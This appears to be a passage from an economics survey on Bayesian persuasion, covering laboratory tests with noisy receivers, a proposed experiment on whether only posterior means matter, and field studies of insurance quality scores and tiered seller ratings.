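Even harmless-looking noise in receivers' choices can distort tests on choice data. In 1,000 rounds, Wu and Ye's noisy detector would produce 440 red reports and 560 blue ones. At the observed choice rates, receivers would guess blue about 612 times, and the ball would be red in about 43 of those cases. The revealed posterior probability of red is therefore 0.07 for a guess of blue, when it would be 0 without mistakes, and 0.66 for a guess of red. Both actions are optimal at these posteriors, so No Improving Action Switches holds.

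These data violate the second axiom, as the courtroom data did when a tenth of the acquitted defendants were guilty. By the test in *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion*, no sender who strictly gains from informing the receiver could have produced them. Yet a sender did choose this signal, and had a good reason to. The data fail the test only because the receivers made mistakes.

A practical version of the test would need to estimate these mistakes along with the sender's payoffs. A single error rate would not be enough, since receivers erred about 2 per cent of the time after a blue report from this detector and 14 per cent after a red one. The experiments provide little evidence about how well such a test would work when the sender's aims are unknown, because the experimenters set those aims.

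### Experiments on attention

In attention experiments there is no sender, and participants decide how closely to look. Mark Dean and Nathaniel Neligh, in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (2023), showed people screens of red and blue balls and paid them for choices whose value depended on how many of each there were. People paid more attention when more was at stake, as models of costly information predict, but their choices did not fit the entropy cost. A model that allowed attention to respond more flexibly to incentives and made some states harder to tell apart than others fit the choices better.

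That last finding is hard to reconcile with the simplest cost based on posterior means. If information costs k per unit of variance removed, learning which of two equally likely states is true costs kd²/4, where d is the distance between them. The cost is therefore lowest for similar states, but people counting balls on a screen find 49 and 51 harder to distinguish than 30 and 70. Other posterior-mean separable costs may fit this finding better.

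### A direct test of whether only the mean matters

The experiments by Nguyen, Wu and Ye, and Fréchette and colleagues all use two states. With two states, the posterior mean determines the whole posterior, so their results cannot test whether only the mean matters. No persuasion experiment seems to have compared messages that lead to posteriors with the same mean but different spreads.

Such an experiment could be fairly simple. Suppose there are 30 cards, each worth 0, 1/2 or 1. A computer draws one at random and sends the receiver message A, B or C. Ten cards lead to each message:

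| Message | Cards worth 0 | Cards worth 1/2 | Cards worth 1 | Posterior mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0.5 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| C | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.1 |

The receiver then chooses between the value of the card and a sure amount t, which varies between 0.3 and 0.7 from round to round. If only the mean matters, receivers should take the card equally often after A and B at every t. Receivers who ignore the messages would also do this, but message C helps identify them because they would respond to it in the same way as to A and B.

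Risk attitudes could explain a difference between A and B. Someone whose utility from money is the square root of the amount would value A at 0.39 and B at 0.29, and so would take the card more often after A.

Some errors in updating could also produce it, but others would not. A conservative receiver who moves only halfway from the prior to the posterior has the same mean belief after A as after B. A receiver who neglects the prior and starts by treating the three values as equally likely would calculate a mean of 0.59 after A and 0.67 after B, and so would prefer B.

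The two effects can therefore cancel. A receiver with square-root utility who also neglects the prior would value both messages at about 0.49 or 0.50, almost exactly like a risk-neutral Bayesian. To separate the effects, the experimenter can vary how receivers are paid and what they see:

| | Receiver sees the ten cards behind the message | Receiver must work out the posterior |
| --- | --- | --- |
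| Card's value paid in money | Risk attitudes | Risk attitudes and updating errors |
| Card's value paid as the chance of winning a fixed prize | Neither | Updating errors |

The cells show which of the two could make choices differ between A and B. In the bottom row, a card worth 1/2 gives a 50 per cent chance of the prize, and the alternative gives a chance of t. Anyone who maximises expected utility, whatever their attitude to risk, then cares only about the overall chance of winning, which is z for the card. In the left-hand column, there is nothing to update. A difference between A and B in the bottom-left cell would damage the theory most, because it would mean that people treat a gamble over chances of winning differently from a single gamble with the same overall chance.

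The experiment should vary t because random mistakes could also differ between A and B if one is harder to evaluate. Risk aversion makes receivers less willing to take the card after B at every t, whereas more random mistakes after B would make them take it less often when t is well below 0.5 and more often when t is well above 0.5.

The earlier experiments suggest two further precautions. The computer should choose the messages, so that receivers have no sender to punish, and the labels should be neutral and swapped between participants. The experiment would also need to be fairly large. When acceptance is near 50 per cent, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points requires about 390 independent choices after each message, and repeated choices by the same person are not independent. A smaller experiment that found no difference would be weak evidence that only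 the mean matters.

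## Field data on ratings and disclosure

Outside the laboratory, a published rating is often the closest thing to a sender's signal. A platform or regulator knows more about quality than buyers do and summarises it in a few grades. Economists have used data on these ratings to estimate what a better design would be worth.

### Scores for health insurance plans

In *Quality Disclosure and Regulation*, Vatter (2025) studies the quality scores of Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers offer to Americans eligible for Medicare. He finds that consumers have limited information and that quality is inefficiently low. A simple redesign of the scores would raise total welfare by the equivalent of 3.7 monthly premiums. More than half of the gain would come from the effect on quality rather than from better-informed choices.

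Persuasion models usually take the prior as given. Here insurers choose quality with the scoring rule in mind, so the rule changes the prior distribution of quality. A coarse score can then do better than full disclosure even if every consumer uses Bayes' rule.

Suppose an insurer sells one plan to two customers at a single price. Each values the basic plan at 10. The insurer can make up to two improvements, each worth 6 to one customer and 2 to the other. It can raise the price by only 2 per improvement without losing a customer, so each improvement adds 4 to its revenue and 8 to the customers' total valuation. The first improvement costs 1 and the second costs 5.

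| What customers learn | Improvements made | Insurer's gain | Total gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The exact number | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Whether there are two | 2 | 2 | 10 |

Under full disclosure, the second improvement costs the insurer more than it earns. If a certificate shows only whether the insurer has made both, a single improvement earns the insurer nothing, and making both is better than making neither. Customers also know exactly what a certified plan offers.

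Vatter finds that scores can outperform full information by correcting inefficient quality choices in a market with few insurers, and that a pass-or-fail certificate attains 98 per cent of the welfare from redesigned scores. Because consumers know that insurers have an incentive to produce quality at the scoring threshold, even a coarse score is informative. But to the extent that insurers hit the thresholds, plans with the same score differ little in quality, so we can learn little from the data about how consumers react to spread in quality.

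These welfare figures depend on the model behind them. According to *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion*, Vatter assumes the functional form of the optimisation problem and then estimates the parameters that best fit the data. Such estimates measure the value of a score if the form is right, but they do not test whether consumers respond to expected quality alone.

### Ratings with a few tiers

*Optimal Simple Ratings* (Hopenhayn and Saeedi, 2026) studies how a designer should divide sellers into a fixed number of tiers. In the model from their earlier paper, *Optimal Information Disclosure and Quality Ratings* (2021), a buyer who pays p for a product of quality x gets x + θ − p, where θ measures the buyer's taste for this market over the outside option. The model assumes that utility is linear in quality, so two products with the same expected quality are equivalent to every buyer. Hopenhayn and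 Saeedi note that one can relax this assumption by changing the distribution of quality, which amounts to relabelling the state, as in the square-root example.

All buyers value quality equally, so in equilibrium the price rises one for one with expected quality z. Sellers with better ratings get higher prices and produce more. Better information therefore moves production towards higher-quality sellers, and total surplus always rises.

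In the simplest case, supply is linear and each seller's output equals its price. If p₀ is the price of a product with expected quality 0, a seller whose product has expected quality z earns a profit of (p₀ + z)²/2. Total output depends only on average quality, so ratings change neither p₀ nor consumer surplus, and the designer can treat profit as the reduced payoff φ(z). Because φ is convex, a designer with no limit on the number of tiers reveals quality fully.

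With a limited number of tiers, the gain over no information is half the variance of the tiers' average qualities. Maximising this gain is the same as minimising the variance of quality within tiers, a standard statistical problem called k-means clustering. Each threshold lies halfway between the average qualities of the two adjacent tiers, because total surplus is the same whichever of those tiers a seller at the threshold is placed in.

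If quality is uniform on [0, 1], two equal tiers capture 75 per cent of the gain from full disclosure, and five capture 96 per cent. If quality is exponentially distributed, with many low-quality sellers and a long tail of good ones, the best two-tier rating certifies only the top 20 per cent and captures about 65 per cent of the gain. Hopenhayn and Saeedi prove that two tiers capture at least half the gain whenever the density of quality is log-concave, and find that five typically capture over 90 per cent.

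When supply is curved, a change in ratings can alter total output and therefore p₀, so a seller's payoff at a given z depends on the whole distribution of posterior means. The mean still summarises each rating, but the designer is no longer averaging a fixed φ, so the price-function theorem does not apply directly. With convex supply, more dispersed prices raise total output and benefit consumers, and the best thresholds are higher than in the linear case. With concave supply, better information reduces output and makes consumers worse off, even though total surplus rises.

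Hopenhayn and Saeedi illustrate the method with data from eBay and Medicare Advantage. With linear supply, one can calculate the best thresholds from the distribution of quality alone, without purchase data. The calculation therefore doesn't test whether buyers care only about expected quality.

### Ordered intervals and a free choice of signal

Both studies concern ratings that divide quality into ordered intervals, whereas a sender in the basic persuasion model can also randomise or pool distant states. Hopenhayn and Saeedi prove that this restriction does not make their designer worse off, because the best rating with a given number of tiers uses thresholds. *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* (2020) shows that ordered intervals also attain the best value of its design problem when sellers choose their quality, although the rating must also give sellers the right incentives.

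For other objectives, the restriction can leave the sender worse off, as it did with the M-shaped payoff. It also affects what we can infer about the sender from the data. For example, a prosecutor who cares only about the number of convictions but cannot randomise does best to reveal guilt fully.

As shown earlier, Mensch's test for senders who do not care about the state rejects the resulting record. The test compares the observed signal with every feasible signal, including those that randomise. It would rule out the prosecutor's true motive because the prosecutor had fewer options than the test assumes. An analyst applying the test to official ratings could make the same mistake, since a regulator may have to rank better products at least as high as worse ones. A valid test would have to compare the rating only with others the regulator could have used.

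### Evidence that would count against the mean

The most direct evidence would come from comparing demand under two rating bands with the same average quality but different spreads. Suppose quality is uniformly distributed, and one platform's "good" band runs from 0.4 to 0.6 while another's runs from 0.2 to 0.8. If buyers care only about average quality and the markets are otherwise alike, demand at a given price should be the same for both bands.

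The difference could be hard to detect. A buyer whose utility is the square root of quality values the first band as much as a known quality of 0.498, and the second as much as a known quality of 0.484. For this buyer, tripling the width of the band is equivalent to lowering a known quality by about 0.014. A study that found no difference in demand might have had too little data to detect one.

Even a clear difference would show only that the mean of *measured* quality is not enough. The mean of some other function m(x) might be. Splitting a band gives a broader test. Suppose a badge for the best 30 per cent of sellers adds 12 to their price, compared with sellers who have no badge. The platform then replaces it with a gold badge for the top 10 per cent and a silver badge for the next 20 per cent. If every buyer values a badge at the average of the same m(x), the new premiums must satisfy

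(1/3) × gold + (2/3) × silver = 12.

Premiums of 20 and 8 would fit, but premiums of 20 and 11 average 14, which no choice of m(x) could explain if nothing else had changed.

In practice, a reform often changes other things too. Sellers may improve to reach the gold threshold, as insurers do in Vatter's model, and buyers may not know the new thresholds. The analyst would need to measure quality again after the reform and check what buyers understood. Hopenhayn and Saeedi (2019), in *Optimal Ratings and Market Outcomes*, cite a study of a suitable reform on eBay, where stricter requirements for a seller's badge raised the market share of high-quality sellers and reduced the sales of those in the middle. The linear model also predicts that sellers with good but not excellent records lose sales, so that pattern alone does not test the model.

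### Why the revealed-preference tests are hard to use

The tests on choice data avoid assumptions about the sender's payoffs, but they require the true state, the prior, the receiver's payoffs and the frequency of each choice in each state. An analyst would need all of this information to apply them to restaurant hygiene grades in California, where an inspection score determines whether a restaurant gets an A, a B, a C or no grade.

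The inspection score could serve as the state and its distribution across restaurants as the prior. But diners may care about risks that inspectors do not measure, and their beliefs about restaurants in general may be wrong. If restaurants clean up to get a better grade, the prior also changes with the grading rule.

Diners' payoffs are even harder to determine, because the analyst would have to know how much better or worse each restaurant is for a diner than the alternatives at each level of hygiene. Differences between people can also completely hide the effect of information. Suppose a rating leads to posterior means of 0.4 and 0.6 equally often. Half of the buyers have an outside option worth 0.3 and always buy, while the other half have one worth 0.7 and never buy. Average quality is then 0.5 among both purchases and refusals, as it would be if the rating had revealed nothing.

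Finally, the analyst needs many choices from the same menu, and each change in price or in the available alternatives creates a new menu. Estimating one choice probability near 50 per cent to within five percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 385 independent choices. Doing this for ten levels of quality in each of five menus takes more than 19,000 choices.

Prices cause another problem for the No Improving Action Switches test. In Hopenhayn and Saeedi's model, prices adjust until every buyer is indifferent between the tiers, so any pattern of choices among the tiers is optimal and the condition always holds. The useful evidence is in the prices, which the test takes as given.

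### When the analyst sees only separate frequencies

Sales records often show how many people bought each product but not how good each purchase turned out to be. The test by Doval and colleagues needs only these purchase counts, the prior and the payoffs.

The test has two requirements. Each action must be optimal at the beliefs that lead to it, and those beliefs, weighted by how often people take each action, must average to the prior. Suppose there are two states, and a customer chooses no plan if the probability of the second state is at most 1/3, a premium plan if it is at least 2/3, and a basic plan in between. If 20 per cent choose no plan, 30 per cent the basic plan and 50 per cent the premium plan, the prior must be at least

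0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.433.

Using the highest belief for each action instead gives an upper limit of 0.767. Information can explain the sales if and only if the prior lies between these limits. With more states, the consistent priors form a convex set whose boundary is described by inequalities instead of two limits.

Doval and colleagues also give conditions under which one source of information can explain choices in several decision problems. Their result would suit a public rating that customers with different options all see.

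In the linear case, the frequencies must also satisfy the slack condition. For the car buyer with a threshold of 0.7 and a uniform prior, this rules out any sales rate above 60 per cent. A check on averages alone would not rule out a rate of 65 per cent, because 0.65 × 0.7 is 0.455, which is below the prior mean of 0.5. *The Core of Bayesian Persuasion* (2023), an earlier version of Doval and colleagues' paper, describes related work that uses the same condition to write the sender's problem as a linear program in the action frequencies alone. It also reports a result by Azrieli and Rehbeck for cases where the analyst knows how often people faced each menu and how often they chose each option, but not which choices came from which menu.

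From the separate frequencies of choices and states, an analyst can sometimes conclude that no information explains the choices, but can learn much less about whether a sender designed that information. Suppose a judge convicts 30 defendants in 100, and the prior probability of guilt is 0.3. If the 30 convicted are exactly the guilty, the record is consistent with a prosecutor who wants accurate verdicts. If 20 of them are guilty and 10 are innocent, the record is inconsistent with any prosecutor who strictly gains from informing the judge, because some of the acquitted defendants are guilty. An analyst who sees only the conviction rate cannot tell these two records apart.
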